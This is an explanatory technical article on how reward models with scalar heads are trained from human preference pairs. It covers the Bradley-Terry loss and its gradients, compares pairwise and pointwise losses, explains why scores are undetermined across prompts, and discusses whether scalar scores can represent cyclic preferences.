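# Pairwise and pointwise training of reward models: how a scalar head learns relative preferences

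## Reward models, preference pairs and the scalar head

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score, which should be higher for answers that people like better. Chatbot developers need this score because a language model on its own only estimates which text is likely, and a likely answer may still be a poor one. A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer, which produces one number instead of one for every word in the vocabulary. Developers then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the answer that a person preferred.

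Annotators judge only which of two answers is better, but the trained reward model can score a single answer on its own. The training loss, the formula that measures the model's error, determines how the model learns such a score from relative judgments. Discussions of reward models often confuse this with the separate question of what replacing the output layer contributes.

### From text to a score

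A language model processes text as tokens, which are words and word fragments. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into a backbone and an output layer. The backbone is a large neural network, typically a Transformer, that takes a sequence of tokens and computes a vector of D numbers, the hidden state, at each token. The output layer, called the language-model head or unembedding, is a matrix with D columns and one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the hidden state by this matrix gives one number, a logit, for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To write an answer, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

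To make a reward model, a developer keeps the language model's backbone and replaces its language-model head with a scalar head, which is a single row of D weights. The score is the inner product of those weights with the hidden state, which is the sum of the hidden state's D numbers, each multiplied by its weight. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a D of 4,096, the language-model head has about 524 million weights and the scalar head has 4,096, plus one constant in some implementations. The score has no unit and no upper or lower limit.

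The backbone computes a hidden state at every token, so the developer also has to choose which one to compute the score from. In a model that processes text from left to right, each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the default as the last real token, which is often a special token marking the end of the text. Software pads short answers with filler so that all answers in a batch have the same length, and the code must step back over the filler to find that token.

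The new head starts untrained, but the backbone has already been trained. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) added a linear head with random weights to a model already fine-tuned to write summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, also started with a fine-tuned model and removed its final unembedding layer. Training then adjusts the backbone and the head together, so the hidden state at the last token ends up different from the one the original language model would have computed. Since a random head gives arbitrary scores, the score's meaning must come from the data and the loss.

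### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected. In an example from *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL*, the documentation for NVIDIA's training library, the user asks for the capital of Germany. The answer that names Berlin has rank 0 and the one that names Munich has rank 1, where lower is better. Neither answer has a score of its own. Most real pairs are less clear-cut, such as two competent summaries of the same post that leave out different details.

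In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on human judgments of short video clips. They asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, annotators used a five-point scale in very different ways. Their mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. A 3 from a harsh grader therefore doesn't mean the same as a 3 from a lenient one. When one annotator compares two items, their harshness applies to both and mostly cancels out.

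Rankings built from comparisons in that study also agreed somewhat better with the group's consensus, with rank correlations of 0.777 to 0.923 against 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings, though the ranges overlap. Personal habits still affected the comparisons. Some annotators never declared a tie, while for others ties made up as much as a quarter of their verdicts. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) describes a small test in which eight raters judged how well captions fit images. To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers converted each rater's grades into comparisons, leaving out items with equal grades. Raters still agreed more often when they had compared directly, and they worked faster.

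Annotators often disagree about which answer is better. Ouyang's team hired about 40 contractors, and those who labeled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and were unanimous on only 57.8% of them. They agreed more on law than on the arts or daily life. A preference label is therefore fairly weak evidence that the chosen answer is better, and a method that treated every label as a hard constraint would soon run into contradictions.

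### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The Bradley-Terry model accounts for disagreement between judgments by treating each judgment as random. It assumes that every answer has a score, and that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts this difference into a probability. The margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 about 73% and a margin of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely the stronger player is to win.

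Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimizing the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected answer and $r$ the score. The loss is 0.69 when both answers score the same, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. The formula contains no target for either score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measurement. Adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, which is why both Stiennon's and Ouyang's teams shifted the finished scores so that human-written answers averaged zero.

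The formula assumes that preferences depend on the individual quality of each item and not on interactions between the two, as *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states for images. No assignment of scores can reproduce the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The logistic curve also approaches certainty as the margin between scores grows, but people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

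For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and nine ranked answers contain 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted within a single pass, because the same few answers appeared in many different pairs. They got better results by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step. This also took less compute, because the model had to score each of the nine answers only once, and subtracting those scores gave all 36 differences.

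After training, the reward model can score a single answer without a second one for comparison. In best-of-N selection, a developer samples N answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both OpenAI teams subtracted a penalty from the score when the language model drifted too far from its starting point. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also lists filtering machine-written training data as a use.

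All of these uses require many scores, so it helps a great deal that each answer needs only one pass through the model. Scoring 16 candidate answers takes 16 passes, while a model that needed two answers as input would take 120 to compare every pair. Because each answer gets its own score, a developer can also set a threshold and drop any answer that falls below it, although the threshold has to be based on something other than the preference comparisons.

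### What "pointwise" and "pairwise" can mean

Writers on reward models use the words "pointwise" and "pairwise" for at least three design decisions, and a good deal of confusion follows.

Reward models can differ in their input, loss and readout. The input may be the prompt with one answer, or with two answers side by side. The loss may compare each answer's score with that answer's own label, such as "correct" or "4 out of 5", or it may depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. The readout is the way the network produces a number. That number may come from a scalar head, from the language-model head (for instance, as the probability of the token "Yes" after a question about whether the answer is good), or from the probability that the language model gives to the whole answer.

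A developer can make these choices largely independently. A scalar head works with either a pairwise or a pointwise loss, and the Bradley-Terry loss works with any readout that yields one number per answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Meta trains the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes one model that takes a single answer as input and another that takes two. Both were trained on preference data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The table compares the standard reward model with three related models.

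| Model | Reads | Loss | Readout | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | One answer | Pairwise: difference between two scores | Scalar head at the last token | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Outcome reward model | One answer | Pointwise: each answer against "correct" or "incorrect" | Scalar head at every token | Lambert |
| Implicit reward model | One answer | Pairwise: difference between two scores | Log-probability of the answer, relative to a reference model | Razin and colleagues |
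| Joint comparison model | Two answers | One label per pair: which answer is better | One output for the pair | Nie and colleagues |

The standard reward model takes one answer as input and is trained with a pairwise loss. The implicit reward model differs from it only in the readout; Razin and colleagues stress that the two can share their data, their loss and the language model they start from. The outcome reward model has the same type of head as the standard one but a different loss, and in practice its labels usually come from checking final answers, so the data differ as well. A standard reward model and a language model trained to answer "Yes" or "No" about single answers differ in both loss and readout, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal which difference caused a gap.

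Such double changes are easy to miss because papers use "pointwise" and "pairwise" in different ways. Nie and colleagues call their one-answer model "pointwise" and their two-answer model "pairwise", but the loss they label pointwise is the Bradley-Terry loss given above, which contains the difference of two scores. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* also calls a Bradley-Terry scorer pointwise, because it can assess an image without a reference image. Liu and colleagues sort models by the form of their output, so they cite Eurus-RM as an example of both a pointwise reward model and the Bradley-Terry objective.

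This usage is coherent as long as the words describe what the model reads. In the older literature on search engines, however, a "pairwise" method is one whose loss is computed on pairs, whatever the model takes as input. That sense is more useful for studying the loss, so from here on "pairwise" and "pointwise" describe only the loss, and a model that reads both answers at once is called a joint comparison model. What another source calls a "pointwise reward model" may therefore have been trained with a pairwise loss.

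### From paired comparisons to InstructGPT

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model for ranking items from paired comparisons in the statistics journal *Biometrika* in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Lambert shows that writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives the logistic formula above. The model estimates a separate strength for each item, so an item that nobody has compared with another has no estimate.

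Web search engines had to score documents that nobody had compared. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) presented RankNet, a small neural network that computed a document's score from 569 features of the document and the search query. In training, they applied the logistic function to the difference between two documents' scores and compared the result with the probability that one document should rank above the other. The network scored one document at a time. Their data had up to 1,000 documents per query, and they wrote that a network that evaluated pairs would be "prohibitively slow for many applications". They also noted that adding the same constant to both scores does not change the ranking, so a loss based on the difference avoids some unnecessary learning. Today's reward models have nearly the same design, with a language model in place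 of the small network and an answer in place of the document.

"Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent", which introduced RankNet, treats the Bradley-Terry model's assumption of underlying strengths as too restrictive. If A is certain to beat B and B is certain to beat C, no set of strengths reproduces those probabilities. Christiano and colleagues, however, adopted the model for deep reinforcement learning in 2017. People compared clips one or two seconds long, and a network learned a score from the comparisons while an agent learned to raise that score. With 900 comparisons, gathered in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which a reward is hard to write by hand.

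Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020, using a language model with a scalar head and the loss in its present form. Ouyang and colleagues extended it in 2022 to the broad range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI. Their reward model had 6 billion parameters and learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts. They used that size even when training a language model of 175 billion parameters, partly to save computing power and partly because training a reward model of 175 billion could be unstable. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. That preference was not due to the reward model alone, since the researchers had also fine-tuned the language model on written demonstrations, but the method spread as the result became known.

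The standard method for training reward models has changed little. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) presents its steps as common background: replace the unembedding with a projection to a scalar, fit the model to preferences with the Bradley-Terry likelihood, then use the score for best-of-N or reinforcement learning. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the Bradley-Terry formulation the default objective for reward models trained on preference pairs. In Lambert's textbook, the core of the training code is three lines that score the chosen answer, score the rejected answer, and take the negative log of the logistic function of the difference. NVIDIA's documentation lists Bradley-Terry models as the only reward models its library can currently train, and includes a script for using the trained model as the source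 of reward in reinforcement learning.

Researchers have proposed many changes to the loss, but according to Lambert none has become standard. For example, Meta added a term to the loss for Llama 2 that widened the required margin when annotators had expressed a stronger preference. Meta removed the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

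## The mathematics: what a pair teaches a scalar score

Training lowers a network's loss through small changes to its weights. Each step computes the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, multiplies it by a small number called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. A preference pair therefore affects a reward model only through the gradient of the loss on that pair, which can be written in one line for a scalar head.

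### The slope for each score

Let $s_c$ be the chosen answer's score, $s_r$ the rejected answer's score and $m = s_c - s_r$ the margin. Lambert gives a second form of the Bradley-Terry loss, which is easier to differentiate:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(m) = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

Its slope with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{dL_{\text{pair}}}{dm} = -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

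The margin grows by one when $s_c$ grows by one, and shrinks by one when $s_r$ grows by one. So the slopes for the two scores are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{pair}}}{\partial s_c} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{pair}}}{\partial s_r} = +\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

If the two scores could move independently, a training step on a pair would raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected answer's by the same amount. That amount is proportional to $1-\sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is the chosen score minus the rejected score. This is the probability the model currently gives to the rejected answer being preferred. It is about 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.5 at a margin of 0, and about 0.95 at a margin of −3.

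The weighting factor is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the rejected answer's score rises above the preferred answer's, so the pairs the model gets confidently wrong have the most weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, calls this weighting a form of implicit hard-example mining, but its description of the gradient as largest when the scores are similar is not quite right. Some of the confidently misranked pairs will be labeling mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for labelers answering at random, which happens to help here because it makes the slope for a badly misranked pair fall back toward zero.

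A label says only which answer won, so it may seem odd that the scores end up with meaningful distances between them. The distances come from disagreement. Suppose many people judge the same two answers and a share $p$ of them prefers the first. The pairs that raise the margin and the pairs that lower it balance when $\sigma(m) = p$, which means

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A 73% majority gives a margin of 1.0, and a 90% majority gives a margin of 2.2. Most real pairs have only one label, so the network has to estimate the size of the majority from similar pairs.

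The logistic function is based on an assumption about annotators that Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each annotator compares the two true scores after adding a personal bias to each. If the biases follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. A normally distributed difference gives the model Thurstone proposed in 1927. The choice matters little for what follows, because any loss that depends only on the difference between the two scores has equal and opposite slopes with respect to those scores.

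### Why shared content cancels

With head weights $w$ and hidden state $h$, the score is $w \cdot h$, and its slope with respect to $w$ is simply $h$. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the head:

$$\nabla_w L_{\text{pair}} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,(h_c - h_r)$$

The same weights score both answers, so the two answers make gradient contributions with opposite signs, and whatever their hidden states have in common cancels. Two answers to the question about Germany's capital are both in English, about Germany and one sentence long. To the extent that the backbone encodes these facts identically in the two hidden states, the pair doesn't change how the head weighs them.

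The reward model must use the same weights to score both answers in a pair. If one network scored the chosen answers and another scored the rejected ones, the first could drive the loss toward zero by giving every answer a huge score, and neither would learn anything about quality.

Some implementations add a constant to the head's output. Raising it raises both scores equally, so its gradient under the pairwise loss is exactly zero, and it keeps its starting value throughout training unless another term in the objective changes it. The backbone's gradient is $1-\sigma(m)$ times the difference between the gradients of the two scores, so whatever those two gradients have in common also cancels. How much remains in a real network has to be measured.

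Sun and colleagues trace the linear case to Springall's 1973 work, which assumed that a competitor's strength was a weighted sum of known features. Under that assumption, fitting the Bradley-Terry model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two competitors' features. A scalar head on a frozen backbone is the same regression, with hidden states as the features.

### The same pair as two separate labels

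Now take the same pair apart. Label the chosen answer 1 and the rejected answer 0, and treat each score as a logit, so that $\sigma(s)$ is the predicted probability of a 1. The usual loss for such labels, cross-entropy, summed over the two answers, is

$$L_{\text{point}} = -\log\sigma(s_c) - \log\big(1-\sigma(s_r)\big) = \log\left(1+e^{-s_c}\right) + \log\left(1+e^{s_r}\right)$$

and its gradients are

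$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{point}}}{\partial s_c} = -\big(1-\sigma(s_c)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{point}}}{\partial s_r} = \sigma(s_r), \qquad \nabla_w L_{\text{point}} = -\big(1-\sigma(s_c)\big)h_c + \sigma(s_r)\,h_r$$

Each slope now depends on only one score. When both scores are zero, the slopes are −0.5 and +0.5, as they are for the pairwise loss, and the gradient for the head is $-\tfrac12(h_c - h_r)$ under both losses. A head whose weights all start at zero therefore takes the same first step with either loss.

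The two losses have the same slopes only when both scores are zero. For the slopes of the chosen score to match, $\sigma(s_c - s_r)$ must equal $\sigma(s_c)$, which requires $s_r = 0$. The slopes of the rejected score match only if $s_c = 0$. The next table shows how much the losses can differ. In each cell with two slopes, the chosen answer's comes first.

| Chosen score | Rejected score | Pairwise loss | Pairwise slopes | Pointwise loss | Pointwise slopes |
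|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.50, +0.50 | 1.39 | −0.50, +0.50 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | −0.12, +0.12 | 0.63 | −0.27, +0.27 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.13 | −0.12, +0.12 | 3.06 | −0.01, +0.95 |
| −3 | −5 | 0.13 | −0.12, +0.12 | 3.06 | −0.95, +0.01 |

The last three rows all have a margin of 2, so the pairwise loss is the same for all three. The pointwise loss is high when the chosen answer scores 5 and the rejected answer scores 3, because the model gives the rejected answer a 95% chance of being labelled 1. Almost all of the gradient then goes toward lowering the rejected answer's score.

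Whether this is a defect depends on what the labels mean. If a 1 marks a correct solution to a math problem and a 0 marks a wrong one, a score of 3 for a wrong solution is a bad mistake. But if the labels come from comparisons, a 1 means only that the answer beat its opponent, so a good answer that lost to an excellent one gets a 0, while a poor answer that beat a worse one gets a 1.

### Average and margin

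The two losses are easier to compare after a change of variables. Let $a = (s_c + s_r)/2$ be the average of the two scores, so that $s_c = a + m/2$ and $s_r = a - m/2$. Multiplying out the two factors inside the pointwise loss gives

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right), \qquad L_{\text{point}} = \log\left(1+e^{-m}+2e^{-m/2}\cosh a\right)$$

where $\cosh a = (e^a + e^{-a})/2$ equals 1 at $a = 0$ and grows in both directions. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, use the same two coordinates to argue for pairwise training, although their pointwise loss treats the scores as probabilities and not as logits.

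The pairwise loss does not depend on the average of the two scores. The pointwise loss does, and its slope with respect to the average is $\sigma(s_c)+\sigma(s_r)-1$, which is positive when the average is above zero and negative when it is below. Training steps therefore tend to move the average toward zero. This movement does not reflect the absolute quality of the answers, because every pair has one answer labeled 1 and one labeled 0, whether both are excellent or both are terrible.

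The losses also differ in how strongly they widen the margin. When the two scores average zero, the pointwise loss simplifies to $2\log(1+e^{-m/2})$, and its slope with respect to each score has size $1-\sigma(m/2)$, compared with $1-\sigma(m)$ for the pairwise loss. At a margin of 4, these sizes are 0.12 for the pointwise loss and 0.02 for the pairwise loss. Pairs that the model already orders correctly therefore keep more influence under the pointwise loss.

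The pointwise loss is always the larger of the two, and the proof takes one line:

$$\left(1+e^{-s_c}\right)\left(1+e^{s_r}\right) = 1 + e^{-(s_c-s_r)} + e^{-s_c} + e^{s_r} > 1 + e^{-(s_c-s_r)}$$

The logarithm of the left side is the pointwise loss, and that of the right side is the pairwise loss. A model with a low pointwise loss must therefore also have a low pairwise loss. This partly justifies training an ordinary classifier on the separate labels and using its logit as the score, as Sun and colleagues propose based on a similar bound. A low pairwise loss does not guarantee a low pointwise loss, as the scores of 5 and 3 in the table show.

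### One training step in numbers

Suppose the backbone produces only two numbers per answer. The chosen answer's hidden state is (1, 1) and the rejected answer's is (1, 0). The first number might represent whether the answer is on topic, and the second whether it names the right city. Both answers are on topic, but only the chosen one names the right city. The head's weights are (1.5, 0.5), so the chosen answer scores 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, the rejected answer scores 1.5, and the margin is 0.5. The learning rate is 1.

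For the pairwise step, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, so the factor is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. The difference between the hidden states is (0, 1). The step adds 0.38 × (0, 1) to the weights, which gives about (1.50, 0.88). The first weight does not change because both hidden states have a 1 in that position.

The pointwise step adds 0.12 × (1, 1) to the weights for the chosen answer, because its predicted probability, $\sigma(2.0)$ = 0.88, is 0.12 below its label of 1. The step also subtracts 0.82 × (1, 0) for the rejected answer, because its predicted probability, $\sigma(1.5)$ = 0.82, is 0.82 above its label of 0. The first weight becomes 1.5 + 0.12 − 0.82 = 0.80 and the second becomes 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.62.

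| | Weights | Chosen score | Rejected score | Margin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (1.50, 0.50) | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| After the pairwise step | (1.50, 0.88) | 2.38 | 1.50 | 0.88 | 1.94 |
| After the pointwise step | (0.80, 0.62) | 1.42 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 1.11 |

Most of the pointwise step changed the weight for being on topic, which does not help distinguish the answers. The step also lowered the chosen answer's score, despite its label of 1, because both scores depend on that weight and the correction for the rejected answer was much larger. Software that averages the losses for the two labels instead of summing them would take a step half as large in the same direction, to about (1.15, 0.56).

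The pairwise step also raised the average score from 1.75 to 1.94. The loss does not depend on the average, but the average changed because the head cannot adjust the two scores independently. The change equals the factor 0.38 times half the difference between the squared lengths of the hidden states, or 0.38 × (2 − 1)/2 = 0.19. Averages can therefore drift during pairwise training, and the loss does not correct the drift.

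With more steps on this pair, the pairwise loss would leave the first weight at 1.50 and keep raising the second. The pointwise loss would eventually make the first weight negative, at about minus half the second, because the two scores then average zero.

### What the pairs leave undetermined

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the constant added to every score can differ from prompt to prompt. A model could add 100 to the scores of all answers about cooking and subtract 100 from those of all answers about taxes without changing the margin between any two answers to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that such shifts also leave pairwise accuracy and the ranking within each prompt unchanged, so the usual accuracy test cannot detect them. A loss that compares scores with human ratings removes this freedom, because it pulls the model's average score for each prompt toward the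 average rating for that prompt.

The shift that both OpenAI teams applied to their finished scores fixes one constant for the whole model but doesn't change the terms that vary by prompt. *Helping or Herding?* removes those terms with an extra penalty, a small multiple of $(s_c+s_r)^2$, so that scores from several reward models become comparable. The sum is twice the pair's average score, so the penalty pulls that average toward zero, which the pointwise loss also does as a side effect. Without the penalty, the terms depend on the starting weights and on what the network generalizes from other prompts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) raises the related objection that Bradley-Terry scores have no trusted threshold for accepting an answer.

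A harder problem arises when each answer has a separate score that isn't computed by a network, as with Bradley and Terry's items. The comparisons form a graph, with a dot for each answer and a line for each comparison. If the lines connect all the dots, directly or through others, the scores have one free constant. If the graph splits into disconnected groups, each group has its own free constant, so scores from different groups can't be compared.

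Ranking chatbots fits this scheme well. In the public arena that Sun and colleagues cite, 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In theory, estimating $N$ separate scores requires on the order of $N \log N$ random comparisons. Reward-model data typically has only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ answers, because each answer appears in just one pair. A graph linking the compared answers would therefore consist of disconnected pairs.

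The shared network gets around this by making the score a function of the text. If answers with exact quantities keep winning in pairs about cooking, training raises the weight on the feature that records exactness. Exact answers about taxes then score higher too, even though nobody compared a recipe with tax advice. A feature that varies within pairs gets a weight that applies to every prompt. The pairs provide no information about how to weight a feature that is always the same for both answers, such as the topic, so the score gaps between prompts that depend on it remain arbitrary.

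Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on fixed text embeddings recovers the true score differences as the number of comparisons grows, provided that the true score is smooth enough. Their error bound is looser when one answer in a pair nearly always wins. They describe the result as recovering the reward up to an additive constant, but if answers are compared only within a prompt, each prompt must have its own constant, by the argument above. Comparing answers to different prompts, as they suggest, would fix these constants relative to one another. They also show that, under certain assumptions about how scores are distributed, such comparisons involve larger differences in quality on average, so annotators would make fewer mistakes. It is less clear whether annotators can sensibly compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as a good recipe and mediocre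 tax advice.

Pairs may also fail to determine the scale. Suppose some set of weights orders every training pair correctly. Doubling the weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss. As the weights keep growing, the loss approaches zero without reaching it, so no finite weights minimize it. In the worked example, the pairwise margin would reach about 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000. The growth slows because the factor $1-\sigma(m)$ shrinks, but the margin never stops increasing. With separate labels, the scores likewise move toward plus and minus infinity.

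Runaway margins are a realistic worry for large networks, which can memorize many pairs. A pair that 60% of people would judge one way usually enters the data with a single label, as if everyone agreed, and the label doesn't indicate that the right margin is 0.4. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to train on the data only once to avoid overfitting. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, clip the scores to a fixed range for numerical stability. Removing the clipping changed their models' average accuracy by only −0.5 to +0.1 points in four settings. Runaway margins are fairly harmless for best-of-N selection as long as the order is right.

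The missing optimum is a bigger problem for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself by applying the same loss to an implicit reward model. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* argues that the Bradley-Terry model does not always have a unique best fit, so DPO can end at any of several solutions, only one of which has the intended linear relation to the true reward.

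### Can one number represent a cycle?

Everything so far assumes that the preferences come from an underlying score. Suppose a third of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two thirds of the group prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. This cycle is an example of Condorcet's paradox, and scalar scores cannot reproduce it. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the three scores are equal, so the model predicts 50% for comparisons that go 67% one way.

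Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, leaving ties aside, a scalar score can reproduce every majority preference if and only if there are no such cycles, whatever loss is used to train it. They estimate that about 6% of all possible mixes of opinion over three answers produce a cycle. If annotators' rankings follow a standard random model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

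That last result is less of a problem for reward models than it sounds. In the random model, called the Luce model, the chance that a random annotator ranks one answer above another follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The cycles arise because a fixed panel of annotators is a small sample, and small samples can produce inconsistent preferences between closely matched answers. The cycles are real if only the panel's preferences matter, but if the panel stands in for a larger population, a scalar that smooths them away represents that population more accurately. One cycle among thousands of answers is also little evidence of how many comparisons a scalar gets wrong.

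The Bradley-Terry loss can also misrank answers when the preferences contain no cycle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three answers and equally many comparisons of each pair. A beats both B and C with a probability of about 52.5%, and B beats C with about 62%. The order A, B, C matches every majority, but the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because its clear win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Labelling each answer separately would not help, since B also has the higher overall win rate, about 55% against 52.5% for A. Scalar scores can represent the order A, B, C, but the loss fails to recover it because it assumes that log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons.

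Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, offer the General Preference Model as a way to represent cycles. Their output layer gives each answer a short vector instead of a single number. In the simplest case answer $i$ gets two numbers, $(u_i, v_i)$, and the log-odds that it beats answer $j$ are

$$u_i v_j - v_i u_j$$

Swapping the answers flips the sign. If $v$ is the same constant for every answer, the expression reduces to a difference of scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If three answers have vectors of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart, each answer beats the next around the cycle with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 70%. Vectors with more components add up several such terms, and with $2k$ numbers per answer the model can reproduce any pattern of preferences among $k$ answers. It still needs only one pass through the network per answer, unlike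 a joint comparison model.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues built artificial cycles from a dataset that rates answers on several criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. No ranking of three answers in a cycle can get more than two of the three comparisons right, so a scalar score can reach at most 67% over complete cycles. Three of the four Bradley-Terry results were within six points of that limit, although Zhang and colleagues liken the model's performance to random guessing. The experiment shows that the vector model can learn cycles, but it does not measure how often they occur in ordinary preference data.

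On ordinary data the advantage is small or absent. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, Zhang and colleagues' best vector models beat the scalar by 7.4 points with a 2-billion-parameter language model, but by only 1.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison at 8 billion parameters on the harder RewardBench 2, where the scalar scored 70.10% and the better of two vector models scored 70.08%. They also prove that vectors of any fixed length cannot always represent a cycle together with an answer that beats every member of it. Their own model, which adds a scalar score difference to a vector term, scored 70.95%.

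Zhang and colleagues trained some language models on vector-based scores and others on scalar scores, then had GPT-4-turbo judge the answers. After three rounds, the vector-based versions had the higher raw win rate in all four settings, but they also wrote longer answers. Once the evaluation corrected for length, the scalar-based versions were ahead in all four.

Most measured rates of cycles come from AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found a rate of 10.8% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A judge who flipped a coin for each of three comparisons would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so some of these rates may mostly reflect unreliable judgment on close calls. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model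 preferences* (2026) suggests that cycles could also arise because a model's choices mix several coherent orderings. If so, a separate scalar for each ordering would describe the preferences better than a single scalar, without any cyclic term.

A scalar is also practical because most uses need a ranking. Best-of-N returns one answer, and reinforcement learning needs a reward for each answer. Even Zhang and colleagues average an answer's log-odds over a set of sampled opponents before training on the result, which reduces the vectors to one number per answer. In a perfectly symmetrical cycle, that number is the same for every answer, as is the Bradley-Terry score. Using the cycle requires a different goal, such as Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to win at least half of its comparisons with any rival. If no answer beats all the others, the solution is to vary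 the answer.

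## Statistical theory: when comparing beats scoring

A pointwise loss uses the average of two answers' scores, while a pairwise loss uses only the difference between them. Which works better with limited data depends on what the average reflects. A pairwise loss discards evidence if the average reflects the quality of the answers, but removes noise if it reflects the grader's mood or the question's difficulty. Researchers have studied both whether to ask people for comparisons or ratings and which loss to use after collecting ratings.

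### Asking people for ratings or comparisons

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) argued that people's comparisons can be better data than their ratings. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, would seem to rule this out, because converting two ratings into a comparison discards the ratings themselves and can never add information. The paper argued that this reasoning fails for people because it assumes that a person compares two items by rating each one and subtracting.

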